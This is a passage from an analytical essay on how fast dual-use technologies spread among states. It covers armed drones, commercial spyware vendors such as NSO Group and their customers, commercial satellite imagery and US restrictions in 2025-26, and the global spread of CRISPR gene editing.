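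Sudan's army has also gained from imported drones. The Africa Center judges that strikes by Turkish TB2s and Iranian Mohajers were crucial to the offensives that pushed the RSF out of much of the Khartoum area in late 2024 and 2025. Neither side had the organisation that the Gillis describe, and foreign governments kept both supplied. But drones did not settle the war. The RSF also used them, including in a strike that nearly killed the army's commander in July 2024 and in swarm attacks on the city of El Fasher. Foreign supporters can cancel out one side's advantage by arming the other, which prolongs a war and leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged. Sudan's experience gives little support to the prediction that drones would not promote instability in poor countries.

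The Gillis also noted in 2016 that only the United States, Britain and Russia had carried out drone strikes outside their own borders. This is no longer true. Congo's army has accused Rwanda of a TB2 attack near Goma, a human rights group reported a Djiboutian strike inside Ethiopia in January 2026, and Niger accused Chad of a strike in October, which Chad denies.

The war in Ukraine fits the Gillis' argument about large drones but not their view of small ones. Ukraine's TB2s struck Russian columns in the first months of the 2022 invasion but were rarely seen after August. When American senators proposed sending Reapers, US officials and Ukrainian pilots objected that Russian air defences would shoot them down. Small drones, however, did most of the damage that the Gillis had expected from other weapons. The Gillis had dismissed drones with limited range and sensors as not very relevant to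 international stability, and thought mortars and car bombs gave armed groups better value. By 2024, drones of all kinds were causing 70% of battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to the Africa Center.

Analysts still disagree about how much drones change war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the developments in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural shift in how wars are fought. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will stay decisive, because countermeasures are improving quickly.

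The organisational half of the Gillis' argument still applies to FPV drones, though in a different form. These drones do not need satellites or hundreds of technicians, but an army has to train thousands of pilots, keep changing its designs as the enemy learns to jam them, and get the new versions to the front. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people in Ukraine's military, government and civilian drone effort, think NATO should worry about the spread of whole systems for training, redesign and supply as well as the weapons. Russia is building such a system. It has set up a separate military school for drone troops and bought 18,000 drones for 450 ordinary schools, according to *Drone Warfare And Officer Training*.

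Wealth helps less with this kind of organisation than the Gillis expected. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that the American armed forces still face in adopting autonomous drones, 25 years after they armed the Predator.

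## Commercial spyware

Spyware is software that gives its operator secret remote access to someone else's phone or computer. The most intrusive products let a government read messages, copy files and switch on the microphone. About 100 states have bought such software from private companies, twice as many as have large armed drones. Dozens of the buyers lacked the skills to make it themselves.

| Measure | States that have bought commercial spyware |
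|---|---|
| Start of systematic records | 2011 |
| First-follower lag | unknown |
| Countries using one firm's products, Hacking Team's, in 2015 | 41 |
| Ten-year count (2021) | about 65 to 80 |
| Count in 2023 | more than 80 |
| Count in 2026 | about 100 |

These are counts of buyers. Few of them are holders in the sense used for drones, because they buy something closer to a rental.

### What a government buys

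Every phone has flaws that its maker hasn't noticed, and an exploit is a piece of code that uses one of them to break into the phone. The maker fixes flaws as it learns of them, so anyone who wants lasting access to phones needs a steady supply of new exploits. A state that runs its own phone hacking needs a permanent staff of researchers who can find flaws, programmers and trained operators, along with disguised servers that it must keep running. The United States, Israel, China and Russia have services that do this.

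A commercial vendor's customer needs very little of this. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, describe leading vendors such as Israel's NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus, as selling a full package of exploits, upgrades, training, help with monitoring targets and continuing service. The most expensive exploits are "zero-click", meaning they infect a phone without its owner opening a link or file. Vendors find or buy exploits in large numbers. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* reports that Google's researchers discovered exploits for previously unknown flaws in 2023 and traced half of those exploits to spyware vendors.

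Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in 2023 that the commercial market gives dozens of states that lack a skills base a capability "that would otherwise take decades to develop", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Nearly 100 countries have acquired cellphone spyware ‘and they’re using it’* (2025). "Decades" is presumably a rough guess about states that start from almost nothing, since nobody publishes how long secret hacking services take to build. But buying the capability is almost certainly faster than developing it.

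Commercial spyware still depends on experts who spent years building their skills. Nearly every member of NSO's research team had worked in Israeli military intelligence, and the founders of Candiru, another Israeli vendor, reportedly served in the army's hacking unit and then worked at NSO. Citizen Lab is a research group at the University of Toronto that examines hacked phones. Its *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* describes the buyers as a "pay-to-play" tier of states, which may be short of engineers but have money. Unlike Libya, which bought centrifuge parts from Khan, a spyware customer benefits from the experts' work, but their tacit knowledge stays with the vendor.

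States that buy spyware can easily lose the capability because they depend on the vendor for new exploits. If the vendor stops supplying them, the customer can break into phones only until phone makers fix the flaws the spyware relies on. A state cut off by its drone supplier could keep flying its fleet until it ran out of spare parts. NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, says it has ended contracts over misuse. The vendor's government can also limit how customers use the spyware. After Estonia made a $30 million down payment for Pegasus, Israel restricted it from using the system against Russian targets.

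Customers may depend on NSO even more than this. The company has long said that only its clients operate Pegasus and that it can't see what they collect. But WhatsApp argued in court in 2024 that NSO runs the spyware itself. Amnesty International, which has analysed internal NSO documents, says the company operates the servers that deliver the spyware and monitors its customers' systems (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*).

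On 2 December 2026 Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, alleged that NSO had "full access" to what Poland's previous government had collected with Pegasus. Tusk says that government eavesdropped on him, and he has an obvious political interest in the charge. But it is not far-fetched, because in 2025 Amnesty found evidence that Intellexa, the group behind a rival product called Predator, had kept the ability to enter its customers' systems remotely. A state that uses commercial spyware may therefore be sharing what it collects with a foreign company.

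### Counting the customers

The most detailed public count is an inventory that Feldstein and Kot compiled for the Carnegie Endowment. It lists at least 74 governments with documented cases of obtaining spyware or digital forensics tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. Police connect a forensics tool to a phone they have seized and copy its contents. The inventory excludes equipment that monitors whole networks.

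Five of the 74 governments in the country table have only forensics firms as suppliers: Argentina, Belarus, Botswana, Hong Kong and Myanmar. China is a borderline case. Excluding these six leaves 68 governments that bought spyware proper.

That number is certainly too low. The same paper cites a European Parliament finding that at least 14 EU members had acquired Pegasus, but its table lists NSO as a supplier to only seven. If the inventory misses half of the best-known vendor's customers in a region with many journalists and parliamentary inquiries, it probably misses more elsewhere. Firms that have suffered leaks are also easier to document. In 2015, hackers took 400 gigabytes of internal data, including customer invoices, from the Italian vendor Hacking Team.

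Intelligence agencies give higher counts. In April 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that over 80 countries had bought spyware in the previous decade. It drew on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. In January 2025 Michael Casey, then head of American counterintelligence, put the number at "nearly 100". The latest figure, which the NCSC gave in April 2026, is around 100, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). The agencies publish neither lists of countries nor definitions, so readers can't check whether they all count the same thing.

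The starting date is harder to settle than for any of the weapons, because nobody has established which state bought spyware first, or when. The Atlantic Council's data on the industry go back to 1992, but the founding of a company doesn't show that a government was using its product. Systematic evidence begins in 2011, so that year is a defensible starting date, but it is too late to be the true one. Carnegie's table lists Azerbaijan as using surveillance technology against civil society since 2009.

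An earlier edition of the inventory found that at least 65 governments had commercial spyware by December 2020, and the NCSC's figure of more than 80 covers roughly the ten years to 2023. The ten-year count is therefore between 65 and 80, compared with three for nuclear weapons, three for armed drones and about six for chemical weapons.

This comparison exaggerates how much faster spyware spread, because it counts spyware from when companies were already selling it abroad, but drones from an American test a decade before anyone exported them widely. A fairer comparison starts both with the export market. The number of states with armed drones rose from about 10 at the end of 2015 to about 50 in early 2026. By this measure, spyware still spread faster, but about twice as fast instead of more than twenty times. The states with armed drones also mostly own their aircraft.

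### Vendors, investors and resellers

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has tried to map the companies behind these sales. The first edition of its *Mythical Beasts* project identified 435 entities in 42 countries, of which only 49 were vendors. The others included 95 investors, 32 holding companies, 20 suppliers of exploits and other components, and 179 individuals. Israel, Italy and India had the most entities. Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025) extended the project's data through 2024 and counted 561 entities in 46 countries, including 43 founded in 2024.

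Nobody knows how much money passes through the commercial spyware market. Feldstein and Kot repeat an estimate of more than $12 billion, which the Atlantic Council traced to a 2019 newspaper article that gave no source.

Resellers and brokers connect vendors with buyers, and often hide one from the other. Graham and colleagues found ten in Mexico alone that sold Pegasus to government agencies, apparently under contracts that disguised both the product and its maker. Some had been in business since at least 2011, yet none appeared in the first edition, because such firms are usually discovered only through leaks or when a new government opens the files. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), a later brief on these intermediaries, calls their opacity a gap in current policy. To find out where a vendor's product ends up, a government may have to trace it through several companies in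 different countries.

In the 2025 edition, the number of American investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31 in a year, making the United States the largest source of investors, ahead of Israel. In late 2024 one of these American firms, AE Industrial Partners, invested in Paragon, an Israeli vendor whose spyware the Italian government used against human rights defenders. In early 2025 another American company, Integrity Partners, invested in Candiru, which the US Commerce Department had blacklisted in 2021.

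Graham and colleagues rightly call the Candiru deal a contradiction in American policy. The blacklist, officially called the Entity List, requires a licence to export goods and technology to a listed firm but doesn't stop an American from buying a share of it. The rise from 11 to 31 investors needs more caution because it doesn't measure how much they invested. A few deals with many small backers could account for much of the increase.

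### Moving out of reach

Israel probably has more power over this market than any other government. Of the 74 governments in the Carnegie inventory, 56 bought from firms based in or connected to Israel, and Israeli law has required such firms to get an export licence from the defence ministry since 2007. Israel has used this power mostly for diplomacy. It refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus, reportedly to avoid a confrontation with Russia, and kept Bangladesh off its list of approved customers for fear that the technology would reach Pakistan.

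Bangladesh still got surveillance equipment through a subsidiary that Tal Dilian, the former Israeli army commander who founded Intellexa, set up in Cyprus and later moved to Greece. From there it supplied Bangladesh's monitoring agency with equipment for intercepting mobile calls and trained the agency's staff, according to a Haaretz report that Feldstein and Kot cite. Carnegie's table also lists NSO among Bangladesh's suppliers.

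Dilian's companies were exceptionally hard to trace. Three were called Intellexa, in Greece, Ireland and the British Virgin Islands, and some related firms listed an empty lot in Limassol as their address. But other spyware firms also operated through companies in several countries. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's inquiry into spyware, noted that whenever Israel tightened its licensing, several companies moved their export departments to Europe, mainly to Cyprus. NSO had subsidiaries in Cyprus and Bulgaria.

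European controls were strict in principle. Between 2015 and 2017, EU members approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology and refused 14. By 2019, refusals outnumbered approvals 81 to 44. But these figures cover only the sales that companies submitted for approval, and companies could choose which member state to apply in. The parliamentary inquiry found that Greece had facilitated the export of Predator, which then reached Sudan's Rapid Support Forces.

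The wider international rules are weaker still. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls, added intrusion software to its list in 2013, but the arrangement isn't legally binding. Israel has adopted the list without joining. Britain and France have since started the Pall Mall Process, a separate set of talks on common rules.

### NSO Group under sanctions

Three Israelis founded NSO Group in 2010. By January 2021 the company was considering a stock market listing at a value of $2 billion. In July, 16 news organisations published an investigation into a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had apparently selected as targets. They identified more than 1,000 people on the list, including 189 journalists and over 600 politicians and officials. On 3 November the United States put NSO on the Entity List.

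The scandal in July, and the caution it caused among buyers, probably did some of the damage to NSO's finances before the listing. Bloomberg reported on 22 November that falling sales had put the company at risk of default, and a measure less than three weeks old can't have reduced sales very far. The listing made recovery harder, because NSO could no longer freely buy American technology and lenders could see that Washington was hostile. Feldstein and Kot write that the listing drove NSO to the verge of bankruptcy, and treat this as proof that economic pressure works, but the timing suggests that the listing was not the only cause.

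WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for using its servers to infect phones, and court filings later alleged that NSO kept exploiting the service after the suit began. A US jury did not award damages until 2025, when it set them at about $168 million. The judge cut this to about $4 million that October but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The order may matter more than the money, since it bars NSO from one of the most convenient ways into a phone. In the same month, American investors bought control of NSO, which was still on the blacklist.

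NSO has survived. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. Starks (2026) reported in September, in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*, that this was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab had confirmed. One confirmed case in eight months could mean that NSO has far fewer customers than before, or that its software has become harder to detect.

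Other vendors have fared worse. Germany's FinFisher closed in 2022 after police raids, and Hacking Team found few new clients after its leak, even under a new name. A determined prosecutor or an embarrassing enough leak can therefore ruin a spyware company, but the Carnegie inventory shows governments moving from FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO, Candiru and Cytrox, the maker of Predator. Egypt used Pegasus and Predator on the same opposition politician's phone.

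Judging by the intelligence counts, the pressure also seems to have done little to keep new buyers out. About eight states a year became customers in the decade before 2023, and six or seven a year have since. That small slowdown could come from rounding, or from the shrinking number of states that haven't yet bought. But these totals include every state that has ever bought spyware, even those that have since lost access, so they would still have risen if sanctions had cut off twenty governments.

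Sanctions may have more effect on the quality of the spyware governments can buy. Below the leading vendors is a second tier of small firms and hackers for hire, and some attackers use free code. One group based in Pakistan slightly modified a tool it had downloaded from a public website. Feldstein and Kot expect that closing the top vendors would push customers towards such suppliers, and think it would be a gain if Egypt or the United Arab Emirates had to use cruder tools. That seems right, because cruder tools usually work only if the victim makes a mistake, unlike zero-click exploits.

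Buyers of commercial spyware have so far faced few consequences. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) reports that victims in Europe face years of litigation while governments invoke national security. The main exception is Poland, where prosecutors announced in December 2026 that they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus.

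## Satellite imagery

In August 1960 the United States recovered film from Corona, a secret satellite that had photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had a similar satellite, Zenit, working by 1962, and China first recovered film from orbit in 1975. No other state could observe military objects from space until the mid-1980s. By the end of 2021 a French operator was selling images about forty times as sharp as Corona's first ones, and almost any government could buy them.

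| First used | Satellite | Access | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Corona (United States) | secret | about 12 m |
| 1962 | Zenit (Soviet Union) | secret | roughly 10 m |
| 1963 | Gambit (United States) | secret | about 1 m |
| 1972 | Landsat 1 (United States) | open sale | 80 m |
| 1986 | SPOT 1 (France) | open sale | 10 m |
| 1999 | Ikonos (United States) | open sale | 1 m |
| 2014 | WorldView-3 (United States) | open sale | 0.3 m |
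| 2021 | Pléiades Neo (France) | open sale | 0.3 m |

### What an analyst can see

The resolution of a digital image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At two-metre resolution, each pixel shows the average colour of a square two metres wide, and an object must fill many pixels for its shape to be clear. Such an image shows large buildings but not a car or a small shed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Satellites, Non-Governmental High Resolution*.

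Analysts distinguish between detecting an object (a vehicle), recognising its kind (a tank), and identifying its exact type (a T-72). On the scale in Pike (1997), *Resolution Comparison*, ten-metre images barely show large buildings, and vehicles become detectable at about 2.5 metres. At one metre, an analyst can identify buildings and recognise vehicles. According to Pike, identifying vehicles is barely possible at 50 centimetres and reliable at 25. The best images now on sale, at 30 centimetres, are therefore nearly good enough to tell one model of missile launcher from another.

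Software has similar limits. Ciolino and Maddox (2024), in *From Pixels to Planes*, trained a program to find aircraft in images blurred to different degrees. It needed a resolution of about 0.86 metres to find most of them, and aircraft with wingspans under 20 metres, which include nearly all fighters, were the hardest to find. Such a program would have been almost useless with SPOT's images but could have worked with those from many of Ikonos's successors.

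Resolution alone doesn't determine how much a satellite image shows, because haze, shadows and the camera's angle also matter. According to SpaceNews, two American intelligence officials set up a team in 1972 that devised a scale for rating images by what an analyst can make out in them. At one grade in the version that IEEE (2022) reproduces, an analyst can tell swept wings from delta wings on a large aircraft, and can detect a train but not its separate wagons.

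### How long the secret lead lasted

SPOT 1 nearly matched the resolution of Corona's first pictures 26 years later, and Ikonos matched Gambit's after 36 years. Gambit's successor was probably producing 30-centimetre images by the late 1960s, which companies did not achieve until 2014, about 45 years later. These figures slightly understate the spy satellites' lead, because a film image is usually better than a digital one with the same nominal resolution.

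The gap widened because the secret satellites improved quickly at the start. Their resolution went from 12 metres to about 30 centimetres in less than ten years, whereas commercial satellites took 28 years to make the same improvement.

Governments caused much of the delay. The United States first licensed a company to build a one-metre satellite in 1994, two years after Russia started selling two-metre pictures from its spy satellites. That was 31 years after Gambit, and the company had Ikonos in orbit five years later. But a company probably could not have found enough customers to pay for such a satellite in the 1970s.

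Commercial satellites caught up faster in radar, which works at night and through cloud. The United States launched its first operational radar spy satellite in 1988, and German and Italian satellites offered one-metre radar images from 2007. If the published guesses about the American satellite's resolution are right, the United States led by about 19 years.

Companies have also increased how often they photograph each place. Corona's film took days or weeks to reach an analyst, and the United States had no satellite that could transmit sharp pictures directly until 1976. Planet Labs, a California company, now photographs all the world's land every day (Litwintschik, *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, 2026), though most of these pictures are too coarse to show what kind of vehicle is on a road. *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q4 2022* (2023), from NOAA, the US agency that licenses private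 imaging satellites, lists the intervals that companies advertise for sharper images. The Finnish company ICEYE offered a new radar image of a site every three to six hours. China's Jilin-1, with 64 satellites, advertised a picture every 15 minutes for part of the morning, at a resolution of 0.5 to 1.2 metres.

### Operators and buyers

| Year | States with their own satellites | States able to buy similar images |
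|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1 | 0 |
| 1970 | 2 | 0 |
| 1985 | 3 | 0 |
| 2000 | about 5 | nearly all |
| 2026 | at least 16 | nearly all |

The second state to have spy satellites followed the first by less than two years, again because the two programmes ran in parallel. Two states had them within ten years of the first and three within twenty-five, fewer than for nuclear weapons. By 2000 France and Israel had them too.

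The 2026 figure includes states that operate satellites with a resolution of about a metre or better, or are home to companies that do. Twelve appear in NOAA's late-2022 survey: the United States, France, South Korea, China, India, Israel, Argentina, Japan, Finland, Germany, Spain and Italy. Russia, Türkiye, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates bring the total to 16. The true number is probably above 20, because several other states, including Morocco, Peru and Egypt, have bought a complete satellite from a foreign manufacturer.

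The column for buyers shows which states could have bought images. Companies rarely name their government customers, so the number that did buy is unknown. Once Ikonos was in orbit, a government needed only money and a willing supplier, and sanctions excluded very few. Access to one-metre images therefore spread to most of the world almost at once, after nearly four decades in which hardly anyone had it. But a government that buys images, like one that buys spyware, still depends on its supplier for access.

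### Resolution limits and exclusive rights

American law lets the government attach conditions to a satellite company's licence, and for years the main condition was a limit on image sharpness. Until 2014 American companies could not sell images with a resolution finer than 50 centimetres to ordinary customers, even when their satellites took better ones. The government then relaxed the limit to 25 centimetres.

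Israel had extra protection under a 1996 US law, which barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign companies. The US government set the limit at two metres and kept it there until 2020, when it lowered the limit to 0.4 metres. By then, according to the satellite-tracking site KeepTrack, the government had acknowledged that twelve companies in eight countries sold images sharper than two metres.

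Since 2020, the American licensing system has placed the lightest conditions on satellites that only match what foreign companies already sell, while those that produce images nobody else offers can face the strictest. By NOAA's count, 71 of the 90 American licences were in the lightest category at the end of 2022 and 19 were in the strictest. Foreign governments have a good deal of influence over American rules, because each time one of them lets its companies sell something better, Washington has less reason to restrict American companies.

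Other governments still hold back some of their best images. In 2022, China did not let its companies sell images with a resolution finer than half a metre, although two of its satellites were advertised at 30 centimetres. India had a satellite that took images as sharp as those from the best American commercial satellites, but it gave outsiders hardly any access to them.

The United States has also restricted images by buying them. When it went to war in Afghanistan in October 2001, its mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of the country for about $2 million a month. KeepTrack describes this as a commercial blackout that did not require the government to use its legal powers. It worked because no other company was selling one-metre images. By 2022, a government trying to do the same would have had to buy exclusive rights from companies in France, South Korea and China,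 and from radar operators in Finland, Germany, Spain and Italy. China would probably refuse any offer meant to protect American troops.

### Cutting off Ukraine and the Middle East

In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to images from the American company Maxar (now Vantor), which it supplied through a government programme. The reason was a dispute with Kyiv over peace talks, which had nothing to do with how Ukraine used the images. The suspension lasted less than a week, and Mariia Kovalenko (2025) reported on the Ukrainian site NewsOboz on 12 March that access was back. Ukraine had temporarily lost its largest source of images, but it could still get them elsewhere, including from an ICEYE radar satellite that a Ukrainian charity had paid for in 2022.

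The restrictions during the war on Iran were much broader. Within days of the first American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Middle East by 96 hours. On 10 March it extended the delay to two weeks. By then, both major American companies were delaying or blocking images of the region, according to Arana (2026) in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* quotes both companies denying that any government had ordered this.

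On 4 April Planet Labs told customers that it would withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely, this time at the US government's request (Shakil, 2026). The decision covered all images taken since 9 March. The company said Washington had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily" (Jerusalem Post, 2026). It would still release some images case by case for urgent needs (SpaceWar, 2026). The US government is these companies' largest customer, which makes its requests hard to refuse.

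Planet Labs began restoring access in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* essay by the researcher Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, describes access as only partly restored by November. The restrictions lasted for much of the year and also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where there were no American troops to protect, according to Ballinger and Toombs.

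American companies stopped showing some places so that Iran could not use the images to target American forces, but Iran got images anyway. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) points to Russia as one source. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, says that Chinese and other companies quickly offered pictures of the same places. Iranian media also published satellite images of the damage. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post located 128 of these and checked 109 against free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2. The newspaper found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, more than the US government had admitted.

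The restrictions may still have had some military value. Ships and aircraft move, so a picture that arrives two weeks late is little help in hitting them, and Russian or Chinese images may have come more slowly or cost Iran more. Nobody outside the governments involved can say how many attacks failed because of the restrictions. But Iran could have found most American bases in old pictures, since buildings don't move. The journalists and aid workers who lost access had fewer alternatives than Iran did.

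### Owning a satellite

Several governments in the region have concluded that they need their own satellites. The Emirati company Space42 has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, all fully operational since June 2026. Pakistan launched five imaging satellites in 16 months. Saudi Arabia has no comparable satellites, and in August it signed a defence agreement with Türkiye and Pakistan, which both have them.

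Kelevitch argues that these states have mostly exchanged one dependency for another. Space42 made its satellites with ICEYE, so the satellites depend partly on Finnish and European export rules. Those rules are also open to American pressure. By July, a diplomatic request from Washington had been enough to delay European images of the Gulf of Oman. China launched all of Pakistan's satellites. Italian and French manufacturers built Türkiye's sharpest optical satellite, and the camera on an older one came from South Korea.

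A foreign manufacturer can refuse to replace a satellite or supply parts, but it usually cannot stop a satellite that its owner already controls from taking pictures. Until their satellites wear out, the Emirates can choose what to photograph, whereas a Planet Labs customer in March 2026 could only request images.

### Outsiders checking on governments

In the 1960s only the superpowers could use satellites to check whether a state was keeping its promises, and they decided what to tell everyone else. Researchers with modest budgets can now do some of this checking. The Open Skies Treaty, negotiated in the 1990s, lets its members photograph each other's territory from aircraft with cameras that have a resolution of 30 centimetres, much finer than any satellite imagery then on sale. Anyone can now buy satellite images of that resolution without permission from the country photographed.

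In July 2018, a month after North Korea promised to work towards giving up its nuclear weapons, analysts in California and the magazine The Diplomat identified a probable secret uranium enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. International inspectors had not been in the country since 2009. Montgomery writes that heat from the building helped reveal it. This is in tension with Kemp's argument that a centrifuge plant gives off too little heat to stand out, though the analysts also had other clues.

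Satellite images could not prove that the building at Kangson, North Korea, was a uranium enrichment plant, and some experts thought it might only make centrifuge parts. In 2024 North Korea published photographs of a centrifuge hall whose layout, according to the IAEA, matched the building. The identification from satellite images was therefore probably correct, but outsiders had no good confirmation for six years, until North Korea released the photographs.

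Montgomery warns that when outsiders publish what they find in open satellite images, a state can learn which facilities are easy to spot and improve its camouflage. Robert Wilson warns in the essay collection *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021) that greater transparency may also affect states with established nuclear arsenals, especially those that rely on satellites to command their forces.

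Independent monitoring of nuclear programmes also depends on suppliers of satellite imagery. Abdel-Ghani (2026) writes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that the American restrictions hampered work including the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme. Independent analysts thus lost access to many images of Iran in the same year that IAEA inspectors were shut out of its enrichment sites.

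## Gene editing

Gene editing means changing a living cell's DNA at a chosen place. The first tools date from 1996, but few laboratories used them. In 2012 two research groups showed that CRISPR-Cas9, a system bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses, could cut DNA wherever a scientist wanted. About ten years later, laboratories in 80 to 100 countries were using it. Very few countries have produced a medicine with it, and there is no public evidence that any has used it to make a weapon.

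| Measure | CRISPR-Cas9 |
|---|---|
| First demonstration | United States and Sweden, June 2012 |
| Next country | Lithuania, September 2012 |
| First-follower lag | 3 months |
| First editing of human cells | United States, January 2013 |
| Ten-year count, countries with laboratories using it (2022) | about 80 to 100 |
| Countries whose laboratories had shared new CRISPR tools by 2022 | 38 |
| First approved therapy | 2023 |
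| States publicly known to have a military capability | 0 |

These are counts of countries with laboratories, most of them in universities. They do not show what any government can do.

### Why it was easier to redirect

Cas9 is a protein that cuts DNA. A short strand of RNA, a molecule chemically similar to DNA, guides it to a matching DNA sequence. When the cell repairs the cut, the gene often stops working, and researchers can also use the repair to insert new DNA. To edit a different gene, they keep the same protein and change only the RNA.

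In the older tools, zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs, the protein itself had to recognise the target, rather than a separate guide, so researchers had to engineer a new protein for every gene. *DNA-guided genome editing using structure-guided endonucleases* attributes their limited use to the labour and expertise this took. With CRISPR, a few specialists engineered the protein once and everyone else could use it, an advantage that A.Q. Khan's centrifuge customers did not have.

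The specialists also gave their work away through Addgene, a non-profit repository in Massachusetts that stores plasmids and mails copies to universities, government institutes and other non-profit bodies. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that carry the instructions for a tool such as Cas9. Addgene's CRISPR collection began in 2012 with 28 plasmids from three American laboratories, according to Shepard's *CRISPR Deposits, Distributions, and Other Stats*. Joanne Kamens, who then ran Addgene, recalls in *Accelerating research through reagent repositories* that most of the early CRISPR laboratories agreed in 2013 to share their materials this way. Some did so before publication, so that their papers could include the order numbers.

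### From three laboratories to a hundred countries

Jennifer Doudna's group in California and Emmanuelle Charpentier's in Sweden published the first paper in June 2012. A team at Vilnius University in Lithuania published similar findings three months later, on 25 September according to Biology Notes Online. The lag was short because the groups were working in parallel. The Broad Institute's *CRISPR Timeline* notes that the Lithuanian team had submitted its paper first. The Broad, a research institute in Massachusetts, has fought Doudna's university over CRISPR patents and has an interest in showing that others were close behind her, but the order of submission is not in dispute.

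Researchers edited human cells only a few months later. Feng Zhang at the Broad Institute and George Church at Harvard published their results on 3 January 2013. *RNA-programmed genome editing in human cells* (Jinek, East and colleagues, 2013) reported the same from Doudna's laboratory on 29 January, and a South Korean group also published that day. Measured by this milestone, the first-follower lag is 26 days, again between groups that had been working at the same time.

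Addgene's shipments are the best evidence of how CRISPR then spread. By 2018 it had sent more than 100,000 CRISPR plasmids to 3,400 laboratories, according to *Addgene keeps flow of CRISPR plasmids fast and affordable* (2018). LaManna and Barrangou (2019) report in *Enabling the Rise of a CRISPR World* that these laboratories were in more than 75 countries. Pyhtila, Kasowitz and colleagues (2023) put the number of countries at about 100 in *The Expanding Dissemination and Distribution Patterns of Diverse CRISPR Plasmids by Addgene*.

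The figure of 100 may be too high, because some laboratories may never have got what they ordered to work, or too low, because laboratories can copy a plasmid and pass it on, and companies sell their own versions. Counts based on publications are similar. *Knowledge mapping and current trends of global research on CRISPR*, a 2023 survey of cancer research, found papers from 83 countries or regions. *The evolving landscape of gene editing therapies for human genetic diseases* found papers from 85 in a different field.

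Most of these countries do little gene editing. Of the 326,557 requests Addgene had received by 2025, 48% came from the United States and 10% from China, and the top ten countries together accounted for 89%. The remaining 90 or so countries averaged about 400 requests each over 13 years. China's share of requests probably understates its position, since it published about a third of the cancer papers and overtook the United States in papers per year in 2021.

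### Research, medicine and weapons

A laboratory that already works with cells can start using CRISPR in research for very little money. Producing an approved therapy is much harder. According to *A Landscape of CRISPR/Cas Technique for Emerging Viral Disease Diagnostics and Therapeutics*, doctors in China were the first to use CRISPR in a patient, treating someone with lung cancer in 2016. Britain approved the first CRISPR medicine, Casgevy, in November 2023 for two inherited blood diseases. Vertex, an American company, developed it with CRISPR Therapeutics, which is registered in Switzerland. Bahrain approved it a few days before the United States did, but as a buyer rather than a developer. Eleven years after CRISPR was first demonstrated, perhaps 100 countries had the research tool, but companies from only two had brought a medicine to market.

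To bring a gene-editing therapy to patients, a company needs clinical trials, specialised manufacturing, and a regulator willing to judge something new, as well as research. Far fewer countries have all of these than have a good biology department. A lack of research has not been the main limit. *CRISPR Technology*, a 2025 review, counted more than 39,000 journal articles and 14,000 patents on therapeutic uses.

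There is little public evidence that any state has a military gene-editing capability. In 2016 James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, listed gene editing among weapons of mass destruction in the annual threat assessment, but he described it as a risk and named no programme. Since 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded defensive work on limiting and reversing gene editing. The US State Department, which accuses North Korea of having a biological weapons programme, said in 2024 that the country could engineer biological products with tools such as CRISPR. If that is correct, North Korea has an ability shared by laboratories in a hundred other countries, and it would still have to produce, store and deliver a weapon.

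It is also unclear what would count as a military gene-editing capability. The Soviet Union altered pathogens for its secret weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s, long before CRISPR, so a state doesn't need CRISPR to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so the zero in the table means only that nobody has published evidence of such a capability.

### The edited babies of 2018

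In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. The twins could pass the changes on to their children. A third child from the same project was born in 2019.

Scientists had tried to prevent births from gene-edited embryos. At a summit in Washington in December 2015, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped to organise, the organisers declared that such births would be irresponsible until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also forbade anyone to start a pregnancy with an embryo used in research, but they carried no clear criminal penalty. When He Jiankui went against both the declaration and the guidelines, the technique was six years old, and any competent fertility clinic with a molecular biologist could have attempted something similar.

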